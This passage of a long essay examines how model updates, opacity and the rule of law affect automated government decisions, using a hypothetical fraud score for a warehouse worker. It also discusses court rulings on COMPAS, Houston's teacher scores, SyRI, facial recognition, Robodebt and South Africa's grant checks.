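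If benefits systems had such plans, the criteria would determine whether the provider could release the update. A plan that required only an error rate of 5% or less would allow it. A plan that also limited new errors to 500 per 100,000 claims would block it, and the provider would have to find out what went wrong with the other 1,000. The important difference from the AI Act's treatment of benefits systems is that a regulator would review the criteria before the provider knew the results.

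These plans apply to medical devices, and other sectors have no obvious equivalent. For example, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports that the guidance on models US banking regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI.

### When an update changes the rule

Caputo's proposal for US agencies starts from administrative law. If an agency rewrote its rules on who gets a benefit, it would normally have to follow a public procedure. An update that changes who gets the benefit can have the same effect, so Caputo would require legal process for any "material" model change. Four factors would guide the decision about what is material:

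- whether approval rates or the distribution of outcomes change
- whether different factors now drive the outputs
- whether the update affects some populations differently from others
- whether the model has a new architecture

The agency would set thresholds for outcomes in advance. After a material change, it would have to give notice, explain the expected impact and update its dossier on the system. Caputo describes this as lighter than full notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's responses. But he also argues that an update that materially alters the standard the system applies in effect amends the rule, and should go through the existing procedure for amendments. It remains rather unclear which changes would require the heavier procedure.

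The factor about outcomes could fail to detect the benefits update. Suppose that 2,000 of the 2,500 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and 500 were wrongful payments, while all 1,500 new errors are wrongful refusals. The corrections turn 2,000 refusals into payments and 500 payments into refusals. The new errors add another 1,500 refusals, so the refusal rate does not change.

The factor about populations would catch the problem if the new errors fell mostly on one group. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants had been on sick leave, like the warehouse worker, and the old version got 500 of them wrong. If the update corrects 100 of those errors but all 1,500 new ones fall on this group, the group's error rate rises from 5% to 19%, while everyone else's falls from 5% to about 2.3%. An agency would see this only if it thought to count people with sick leave separately.

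If the new errors are scattered, the factor about reasoning offers the best chance of catching them. Caputo suggests running the same test cases before and after retraining and using interpretability tools to look for changes inside the network. Comparing the decisions themselves would be simpler but would require a large set, because with 200 test cases the agency should expect to find only about three of the new errors.

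The proposal has one clear advantage over the AI Act's definition, which is that it can treat a change as material even if the agency planned it. None of the 1,500 would learn from a public notice that their own decision was wrong, but the notice would give claimants and their lawyers a reason to ask.

### Freezing a system keeps its errors

One objection to all of these devices is that delay also harms people. If the agency keeps the old version to protect the 1,500, it leaves 2,500 errors that it knows how to correct. The old version may also get worse as the claims change, which is why Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to updates. Caputo warns that full legal process for every small adjustment would stop the use of AI. The AI Act may even encourage leaving systems unchanged, since its exemption for some older high-risk systems ends if their design changes significantly.

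This is a convincing argument against banning updates or making each one go through a long procedure. It is much less convincing against a requirement to look for new errors first, because the agency has more than two options. The versions disagree on 4,000 of the 100,000 files, and if each claim ends in a yes or a no, exactly one version is right about each of those files. The agency could install the update and send the 4,000 files to caseworkers. The new version is right about 2,500 of them (62.5%), so caseworkers who did better than that would bring total errors below 4,000. If they were right 80% of the time, 3,300 errors would remain. The agency would have to keep the old version running to do this, and a supplier may not allow it.

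Developers can also try to prevent new errors during training. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update compatibility", which means constraining an update so the system behaves the same way as before where continuity matters. This would probably sacrifice some of the 2,500 corrections, and it is hard to say in general how many corrections are worth giving up to prevent one new error.

### Whether change blocks the inquiry

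Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is wrong as a general claim. It holds that change after approval prevents anyone from finding out whether a system is the one that regulators or officials approved, but an agency can find out through ordinary record-keeping, by storing each version of the model, instructions and settings and logging which version handled each claim. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for providers of hiring systems, includes one about what they log for each change, such as its date, the person responsible and the justification.

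The premise is right about systems for which the agency cannot keep such records. A supplier may change a model on its own servers without notice, or retire the old version before an appeal is heard. Keeping records is even harder for AI agents, because their memory and the documents they consult can differ with every task, so the agency would have to save both for each claim.

But knowing whether a system has changed is not enough to judge whether its approval is still justified. The sepsis alert in Michigan stopped being useful even though nobody had altered it, and the updated benefits system makes fewer mistakes than the version it replaced. To judge the update, the agency needs to test both versions on the same claims, check the results against reliable answers, and apply a limit on new errors that it set beforehand. The AI Act, the FDA's plans and Caputo's trigger all allow such a test,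 but whether anyone runs it depends on the criteria that a provider, regulator or agency chooses.

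## What the rule of law requires of a decision

Records and tests can show how a system behaves, but not what the agency owes the warehouse worker when it acts on her score. The rule of law is an old answer to that question for the state. Aristotle wanted laws to rule instead of men because he thought passion corrupts even the best rulers. In the nineteenth century, the British jurist A. V. Dicey used the same idea to defend against arbitrary power in a growing state. Theorists still disagree about what else the rule of law includes, so a system may meet one theorist's requirements but fail another's longer list.

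### From Fuller's eight requirements to lists that include rights

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the best-known short list of rule-of-law requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through the story of a king who fails to make law in eight ways. Rules must be general, public, made in advance, intelligible, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must actually apply them as announced (congruence). The list does not require the rules to be fair. People can plan their lives around a rule they know, even a harsh one, but not around a secret rule.

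In a 1977 essay, Joseph Raz started from a similar idea, that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. He added the institutions this depends on, including independent courts, fair hearings and judicial review of officials' actions. But he kept rights and democracy out of the definition, and accepted that an undemocratic state could in principle satisfy it. According to *The Rule of Law* by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2024), Raz thought that if "the rule of law" meant the rule of good law, explaining it would take a complete social philosophy, and the term would have no use of its own.

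Jeremy Waldron thinks Fuller's list needs a second list alongside it, of procedural requirements. In an essay in *Getting to the Rule of Law*, he argues that government should not impose a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone without procedures that include a hearing. People must be able to put their case and examine the evidence against them, and the tribunal must give reasons that respond to what they argued.

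The longest lists of what the rule of law requires include human rights. The British judge Tom Bingham put them among his eight ingredients because he could not accept that a state persecuting a minority under carefully drafted laws was observing the rule of law. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, takes the same view. Its list, *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), has seven benchmarks: legality, legal certainty, prevention of abuse of power, checks and balances, equality, access to justice and constitutional review. For private AI providers, it also includes a question about an independent mechanism to oversee how AI is used.

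The sceptic about AI needs only the undisputed parts of these lists. The demands most at stake for the worker are public rules, stability and congruence, which come from Fuller, and reasons and independent review, which come from the procedures that Raz and Waldron defend.

### Smuha's "algorithmic rule by law"

Smuha draws six principles for public authorities from European law: legality, legal certainty, a ban on arbitrary power, equality before the law, judicial review and the separation of powers. She contrasts the rule of law with rule by law, in which law is an instrument of government power and no longer protects people from the government. This can happen deliberately, or because officials apply a rule rigidly without thinking about its purpose.

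Smuha (2024) argues in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* that software can bring about the same result. Her argument begins with the translation of legal text into code. In the worker's case, someone has to decide whether the month of sick leave counts if her employer should have reported it but did not. An official can consider the rule's purpose and hear arguments on both sides. According to the research project COHUBICOL, people can contest the law in this way because its concepts are open-textured. A programmer has to choose one reading in advance, usually without a public procedure, and the program then applies it to everyone.

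For example, Smuha cites Virginia Eubanks's finding about Indiana's automated welfare system, which was planned from 2006. The system treated even small departures from the application process, such as a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, which led to a denial of benefits. Caseworkers could not easily correct these errors.

Smuha identifies five features of algorithmic rule by law. Authorities put efficiency ahead of justice, and developers gain power that trained officials used to hold. Code applies one narrow reading of the law without exceptions. Courts and parliaments lose the information they need to hold the executive to account. Finally, the government comes to depend on infrastructure that a few people can change almost unnoticed, and that a later government could use for worse purposes.

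Smuha's account is convincing evidence that this can happen. It is little help in judging how often, because she deliberately chose harmful examples and calls it a worst-case scenario in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2026). Her examples also have different causes. The Indiana system failed because its rules were inflexible, a fault that anyone with access to the rules could have found. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials read the law so strictly that parents who could not document part of their costs had to repay a whole year's benefit, and software let officials apply that reading on a larger scale. Neither case shows that a learned model's opacity was the main problem.

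### Testing the fraud score against Fuller's list

Stanley Greenstein argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Flourishing and the Rule of Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that mathematical complexity and trade secrecy make AI systems inaccessible to the people they affect, who therefore cannot contest them. The worker's fraud score is a good test of this claim because it comes from a learned model and delayed her payments.

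The rule on who is entitled to benefits stays public whatever software the agency uses. But the rule on whose payment the agency delays could be public without being intelligible, in Fuller's terms. Even if the agency published the threshold, the factors and all the parameters, the worker still could not tell what would raise her score.

Tax authorities also keep secret how they choose which returns to examine, and a defender of the agency could cite this practice. It seems acceptable as long as being chosen does the taxpayer little harm, but a delayed payment can mean missed rent. The harm can also be serious under Poland's STIR system, which flags suspicious bank activity. Smuha reports that the tax administration can use STIR's information to freeze a company's accounts, and that disclosing the algorithm or its risk indicators without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison.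 A company can therefore lose access to its money under criteria that nobody may tell it. This secrecy results from a choice by Polish legislators rather than from machine learning.

Smuha also argues that people's rights should depend on their own actions and situation, not on their resemblance to others. This objection applies even to transparent systems. A scorecard that anyone could read would break the principle if it added two points for warehouse work. The objection is strongest when a score decides the outcome, and much weaker when the score only sets the order in which investigators open files, since they have to open them in some order.

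Stability is harder to apply to a rule that nobody could follow. If retraining lowers the worker's score from 0.81 to 0.68, it does not upset her plans, because she never knew what the model would do. This does not excuse the agency, since stability is supposed to protect people's ability to plan and the model's opacity had already taken that away. Retraining does raise a problem of equal treatment, because two people with identical files may get different results in March and April although neither the law nor the facts have changed. The agency could reduce this problem by updating the model only on announced dates and explaining why, as it might with new guidance to staff.

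Results can also be unstable when the software stays the same. Britain's Universal Credit recalculates benefits every month from recent earnings. Smuha describes how the calculation ignored how often people were paid, so it overestimated earnings in some months and underestimated them in others, and payments rose and fell under the same formula. Someone paid every four weeks, for example, sometimes has two paydays in one month.

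A learned model compares best with human staff on congruence, the match between rule and practice. Suppose the agency's published policy is that sick leave must not count against a claimant. Even if the model is opaque, an auditor could run 10,000 old files through it twice, with and without the sick leave. If 300 files exceed the threshold only when the sick leave is included, the agency is breaking its own policy.

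But software also makes it easy to change practice everywhere at once. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool to recommend whether to detain or release people. Smuha reports that after President Trump ordered wider detention, the agency changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. This gave officials less room to treat an unusual case differently, though the president's order was public. With a learned model, an agency could get a similar effect by changing the labels in the training data, which outsiders would find much harder to spot.

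### The cause of a decision and its justification

Opacity should matter most for the demand for reasons, but "reason" can mean either the cause of a decision or its justification. The cause is whatever produced the decision, and the justification is the facts and legal rules that support it. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in 1929 that he often reached decisions by a hunch. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued that how a judge arrives at a decision is a separate question from whether the judge can justify it.

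If courts need only the justification, opacity matters much less. The argument has three steps:

1. A decision is lawful if the facts and the law support it.
2. A court can check this support without knowing what produced the decision.
3. An agency may therefore use a system that nobody can read, as long as an official can give adequate reasons for each result.

This argument works for the refusal at eleven months, where the statute allows only one answer once everyone agrees on the facts. It fails where the agency has a choice, because its first step is then false. Courts in many countries will strike down a decision made on a prohibited ground such as race, or for an improper purpose, even if another official could lawfully have reached the same result.

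Suppose 10,000 claims each contain a discrepancy serious enough to justify an investigation, but the agency has staff for only 1,000 investigations and uses the model to select the claims. Foreign-born claimants filed 2,000 of the claims and are the subject of 600 of the investigations. Their chance of being investigated is 30%, against 5% for everyone else (400 out of 8,000). The agency can send each of the 600 a truthful letter citing the discrepancy that justifies the investigation, but the letter would not explain why the agency chose this person over thousands of others with similar discrepancies.

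The gap between 30% and 5% does not prove discrimination, since the foreign-born claimants' discrepancies might be larger. An investigator would have to compare similar files, or change the place of birth and run the model again. But nobody would think to investigate if they accepted the letters as a complete explanation.

Something close to this happened in the Dutch childcare case. According to Smuha, the tax authority's model used citizenship as one indicator of fraud and picked out applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. The authority could justify a demand for repayment by citing missing paperwork, even though citizenship had influenced whose paperwork it checked.

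A court sometimes needs to know what caused a decision, but it rarely needs to know every cause. It has to rule out unlawful causes, and rerunning the model with one factor changed can help it do that even if the model is opaque.

Justifications are also less useful if software writes them after the result is fixed. Officials who have to write down their reasons sometimes find them inadequate and change the decision. If one model sets the score and another drafts the letter, that check disappears. The agency could restore some of it by having the investigator write down what looks wrong with a file before seeing the score. If nothing looks wrong, the score alone would have to justify the delay, and it is weak evidence about any one person.

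In the same example, an independent tribunal that hears only the worker's appeal sees one file and one plausible letter. Smuha notes that judicial review generally covers only the challenged decision, not others made by the same system, and that people need some grounds for suspicion before they can bring a challenge. To find a pattern like the one above, a tribunal needs figures for the whole system and the power to order tests. Opacity makes both more important, but a tribunal would also need them if a biased manager were picking the files by hand.

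### Officials and juries are opaque too

If opaque reasons make a decision unacceptable, human decisions may be unacceptable too. Psychologists have good evidence that people do not always know why they made a choice. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. An official who turns down a claim may also be wrong about why they did so. In common-law countries, criminal juries usually give no reasons at all.

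Government as a whole can also be opaque. Caputo quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens as saying, during deliberations over a technical dispute about emissions rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The choice is often between two kinds of decision that outsiders cannot fully understand.

When one model replaces many caseworkers, its errors can be concentrated in one group and harder to correct, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose 100 caseworkers decide 100,000 claims and get 5% wrong, and 10,000 of the claimants have been on sick leave. If the errors are unrelated to sick leave, about 500 of these 10,000 people get a wrong decision, which a second caseworker who looks at the file afresh will usually correct. A model could also make 5,000 errors, but all in the sick-leave group, so that half the group gets a wrong decision. Running their files through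 the model again would repeat the errors.

Smuha reports that a flaw in the Swedish employment service's system wrongly stopped the benefits of about 70,000 people. Human staff can make uniform errors too, for example if they all work from the same faulty manual, and a developer can correct a program faster than an agency can retrain its staff. But Smuha cites research by Peeters and Widlak showing that errors spread easily between government databases, whereas corrections do not. The possible scale of errors is therefore a good reason to test a system before using it and to keep checking it, but not a general reason to prefer human decision-makers.

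The other reply is that officials are answerable. A tribunal can question an official about the sick leave, and the agency can discipline one who lied. The stockings experiment weakens this reply, because an honest answer may still be wrong. But the answer is still useful. If an official says that sick leave played no part, others can check that claim against the official's other decisions, and the worker can argue back before the decision becomes final.

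Juries don't give reasons for their decisions, but the procedure around them makes up for this. Both sides present evidence in open court, a judge instructs the jurors, and they decide one case. The worker gets nothing like this before the fraud score delays her payments. The jury is therefore a poor precedent for letting someone decide without giving reasons when there has been no hearing.

The head of the agency, unlike a model, can be held accountable for a decision. That accountability means little unless the agency knows what the model does, which may be difficult if a contractor made the important choices. This is the most persuasive part of Smuha's concern about developers' power, but an agency can address it in the contract.

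### The case that algorithms make government easier to inspect

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires government to explain why it does it. They argue that machine learning can satisfy US law on both counts, because the law has never demanded total disclosure. An agency would have to explain what it designed the model to predict, what data it used, and how it checked that the model works, but not how each factor affected each score.

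That seems right as an account of how to justify using a model. It is less satisfying for the worker, who could accept that the model is accurate on average and still think it is wrong about her.

Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to handle complicated problems, but the more expert governments become, the harder it is for courts, legislatures and voters to follow what they do. He dates the trap to 1887, when Congress created the first modern federal regulatory agency to deal with the railroads. The usual remedy has been more procedure, which adds its own complexity. When the US government recently revised a single number in its limits on fine-particle pollution, the process took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble.

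Caputo thinks general-purpose AI could make all this easier to understand. It could translate technical material, find the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and let a court or a member of the public ask questions about a record too long for anyone to read. He argues that existing systems can do a basic version of this, although each use would need its own testing and safeguards.

The AI tools used to explain decisions are also opaque. A summary could leave out a crucial assumption, and a judge who relied on it would not know. This risk is greater if the court and the agency use the same model, since both could miss the same thing. But a tool can be useful for oversight without being perfectly reliable, because when it points to a page in the record, the judge can read that page. AI is therefore better suited to finding possible problems than to certifying that there are none.

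The claim that algorithms make decisions more consistent also needs some qualification. A single version of the fraud model gives identical files the same score, which no group of caseworkers could promise, but people still have to produce the files. Poland introduced a system to profile unemployed people partly because local offices had been doing it inconsistently. Smuha reports that the Polish organisation Panoptykon found large differences between offices even after that. Officials explained the questions in different ways. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would have recorded it either as too much competition or as health restrictions and a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on the person.

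The better argument is that automated decisions are easier to study. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model helped child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate. According to Smuha, researchers with access to the data found that the model alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the staff did. This finding counts against the model but supports Caputo's point about inspection, because researchers could compare the model's scores with the staff's decisions. Researchers with access to a model can also test it repeatedly on the same case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker.

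### Premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 is that those who exercise power must answer for it, both under law and to the public. For the state, every account from Fuller's to Bingham's supports accountability under law. Accountability to the public needs a separate argument based on democracy, because independent courts alone would satisfy Raz's account. It seems sensible to apply similar demands to companies that perform public tasks or have power comparable to the state's, as the Venice Commission argues. This could cover a dominant credit-scoring company, but probably not a small employer that uses software to sort applications.

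Premise 2 is too strong in holding that answering for a decision requires finding out why it was made and whether the system is the one that was approved. Courts and claimants need a justification they can check against the facts and the law, and a way to find out whether an unlawful ground made a difference, but they do not need the full cause of every decision. An opaque model can meet the first need when the law settles the answer, and the second if someone independent can test it. The fraud score is less able to meet the first need, because an 81% likelihood of fraud justifies looking at the worker's file but is a poor reason to withhold her money.

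The rule of law also allows the system to change. A government may change its rules if it does so openly and does not apply the new ones retroactively. But the worker needs to know which version of the system affected her, and a tribunal needs to be able to examine that version. Whether she gets this depends on how much judges are willing to demand from the agency.

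## How courts have judged automated government decisions

Judges in several countries have ruled on secret risk scores, facial recognition and automated benefit checks. They asked whether the government had a legal basis for using the system and whether anyone could show that its results were right. In most cases, they ruled without learning how the software worked.

### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

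Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

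Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judges could see how the tool weighed each factor. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers listed in it, such as his twelve earlier arrests. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

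The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Every report with a score must also carry a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

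These safeguards are weak. Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested twelve times, but not how much those arrests added to his score or whether the program had calculated it correctly. A judge learns from the warnings that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, and so cannot know how far to discount it. The commentary in JURIST argues that the court overestimated judges' ability to understand the scientific limits of risk assessments. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

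A court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy. Houston's school district licensed a program called EVAAS from the software company SAS, which rated teachers by comparing their students' progress on tests with the state average. The program divided each result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and put teachers who scored below −2 in the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS withheld the code from the teachers and the district, and the district never audited the scores.

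Nine teachers and their union sued the Houston school district in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed their central claim to go to trial. A district that dismisses a teacher must explain why in enough detail for the teacher to show any error, and these teachers could not check their scores for errors. Their expert had failed to reproduce the scores even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district had also said it could not correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

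Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling that two air traffic controllers had been unfairly dismissed over drug tests because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The Houston district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that if the secrecy prevented a fair process, the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

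The two courts differed more about how much the score had mattered than about secrecy. Houston's district also said that the score was only one factor, but Smith looked at its dismissal targets and did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score. The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's own account of how much the score had mattered. Smith's approach is more reliable, because a judge who has seen a high score cannot really know what he would have done without it.

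The district settled with the teachers before a final judgment. According to the teachers' union AFT, it agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 towards the lawsuit's costs. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar ruling in West Virginia. A vendor's secret algorithm cut a disabled woman's Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000, and she could no longer stay in her family home. The court ruled for her because the vendor had disclosed neither the factors in the algorithm nor a rationale for her result.

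### Who has to prove that a system is justified

In the Dutch SyRI case, the government carried the burden of proof. Legislation from 2014 allowed authorities to combine records on work, tax, benefits, housing, debts and other matters to flag people for fraud investigations. The government disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued.

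The Hague court stopped SyRI without being able to inspect it, which counts against sceptics about oversight, although they can cite the court's admission that it lacked information about the system. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that interferes with private life must justify doing so, so the missing information weakened the government's case. In February 2020 the court held that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the interference, and declared that it had no binding force. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

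Six months later, the Court of Appeal in London ruled on live facial recognition in *Bridges v South Wales Police*. The police had scanned the faces of crowds in Cardiff, compared them with a watchlist, and deleted the data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a local resident, brought the case over two occasions when he believed the cameras had scanned him. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, so nobody in court could establish whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

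The judges found the legal basis for using the cameras inadequate because police policies left officers too much discretion over where to use them and whom to put on a watchlist. They also found, without needing to establish that the software was biased, that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out. The manufacturer may have withheld information because it was commercially confidential, but that did not release the police from their duty.

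Canada's Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). It held that the prison service had broken a statutory duty to keep accurate information by using risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tools worked for them. The evidence in *Loomis* had much the same gap, since no study had validated the tool for Wisconsin. Canadian law required the government to fill that gap, while the Wisconsin court required only a warning in the presentence report.

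A ruling about a system's legal basis may change the rules for using it without ending its use. South Wales Police later resumed live facial recognition under revised policies. The new policies are an improvement if they limit who can end up on a watchlist, but they would disappoint anyone who objects to scanning crowds at all. The Court of Appeal had accepted that the scans were a proportionate interference with Bridges's privacy.

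### Simple rules that broke the law

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automation can be unlawful even when its central calculation is simple. From 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging their earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. The agency asked people to explain such discrepancies, and those who could not find old payslips could end up with a debt they did not owe.

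The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, and an average cannot show that. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the government did not appeal against them but kept the scheme running. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government dropped her debt, which left her with little to argue about in court. In November 2019 it conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. In 2021 a judge approving a class-action settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

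Robodebt therefore shows that a readable model is not enough to stop an unlawful scheme. Officials could see exactly how the calculation worked, and some knew of the legal problem from the start. The scheme lasted because nobody with the power to stop it did so, and because it left people to disprove debts that the government should have had to prove.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with almost no income. The social security agency automatically checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Under the rules challenged in court, an applicant failed the bank check if more than R624 arrived in the account that month, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative. The database check could exclude people because of an outdated record, for example one that still listed them as receiving student aid. People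 could apply and appeal only online, and could not submit new evidence on appeal.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the Gauteng High Court declared both checks unconstitutional. Judge Leonard Twala did not need to examine any code because the regulations described the checks, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the government had not contradicted evidence from rejected applicants. In its own reports, the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument. Twala concluded that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. He ruled that "income" means money people receive regularly from work, business or investments, and ordered the government to accept applications in person and new evidence on appeal.

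The number of people the software wrongly excluded is less certain. The claimants cited research suggesting that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million people. Approvals also fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a similar fall to the updated digital process. But the new regulations of April 2022 also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so some of those people lost the grant because the rule had changed.

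The government appealed. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 that the system has about 15 million people in it and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". They admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude applicants but said those applicants could appeal. The scale is a good reason to automate the checks, but not to reject people just because they fail one. The agency could approve clear cases automatically and ask everyone else to explain the deposit or the old record before it rejects them.

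The appeal court has not yet ruled. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November that judgment was still pending and that the government had put its plan for a permanent income grant on hold until the court rules. The agency still checks bank accounts every month. In the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), one of the claimants alleges that the Treasury has pressed the agency to extend such checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

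All of this software could have been built without machine learning, and the High Court made no general ruling on AI. The appeal may go further, because the court has admitted the Global Center on AI Governance as a friend of the court, an outside body that can offer arguments. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* says the centre will argue that using such technologies without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory.

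### The duty to inquire

An older principle of English law could apply when an official formally makes a decision but relies on a machine's recommendation. It comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. It had little time to choose the next intake, and teachers threatened not to help. The education minister decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

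The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the same duty covers AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Before using a score of 0.81 to delay the warehouse worker's payments, the agency would need some basis for believing the supplier's account of what the score means. Test evidence could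 provide that basis, so an investigator would not have to understand the model's parameters.

The duty to inquire may require little in practice. An authority mostly decides for itself how far to inquire. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. A court won't intervene merely because further questions would have been sensible. Huq reports that the administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts this is enough for AI. Craig argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability is central to a rational decision.

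Suppose the supplier of the fraud model reports 94% accuracy on claims from another country. If the agency never asked for any evidence, it would probably lose under either approach. If it read the supplier's report but never tried the model on its own claims, a judge applying *Wednesbury* might decide that a reasonable agency could rely on the report alone. A judge reviewing more closely would ask why the agency had not tested the model on, say, 1,000 closed files. Craig's concern is practical because many agencies that buy software probably read the supplier's report but don't test the model themselves.

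The rest of the Houston ruling gives some support to Craig. The teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. Education Week (2017) reports that, among other flaws, the method put teachers of English learners and of high-achieving students at risk of lower scores. Smith took the teachers' criticisms at face value but still dismissed the claim, because the constitutional test lets governments use blunt tools that produce only marginal results. American rational-basis review differs from the *Wednesbury* standard, but the result shows that evidence of unreliability may count for little when judges apply a lenient test.

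### Late rulings, cautious judges and few claimants

Even successful challenges took roughly three to six years from the start of a scheme to a ruling against it.

| System | In use or authorised from | Ruling against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teacher scores | 2011 | May 2017 | Settlement restricting their use |
| SyRI | 2014 | February 2020 | Government ended it |
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | Refunds and a class-action settlement |
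| South Wales facial recognition | 2017 | August 2020 | Police resumed under revised policies |
| South African grant checks | 2020 | January 2025 | Checks continue during the appeal |

Refunds can repair some of the harm from a wrongful debt, but a late payment does little for someone who went hungry while waiting for a grant. Delay is also a particular problem when systems change, because by the time a court rules on the version that scored a claimant, the agency may have replaced it several times and can argue that the faults are gone.

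Judges also avoid making decisions they think belong to elected governments. Twala found that the South African grant had lost value unlawfully, but he ordered the government to produce a plan for raising it rather than setting the amount himself. On appeal, the Treasury argued that even this went too far, since meeting the claimants' demands could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. This restraint is reasonable for budgets, where courts lack both expertise and a mandate from voters, but less reasonable for the accuracy of a database, which is a question of fact that judges can decide from evidence.

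The biggest limit is probably that few people sue. A grant of R370 a month comes to R4,440 a year, which would not pay for a constitutional case, so organisations brought it instead. Unions or civil-rights groups also brought the Houston and SyRI cases. A government can give in to each person who complains, as it did with Masterton, and so keep individual challenges from setting a precedent. Katyal adds that people subject to a biased decision may never realise it was biased. With Robodebt, people at least received a letter demanding money. The warehouse worker might only notice that her payment was late, and she could hardly challenge a fraud score nobody had told her about.

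## Rights to an explanation, a human decision and a challenge

To dispute her fraud score, the warehouse worker needs to know that software scored her claim, why the score was so high, who can reconsider it, and how to challenge the result. These correspond to four legal rights: notice, explanation, a human decision and contestation. A law can grant one without the others, although people often treat them as a single "right to explanation". For example, the agency could tell her that software scored her claim without explaining the score, or let an official reconsider the claim without knowing what the software did.

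### Where the four rights stand

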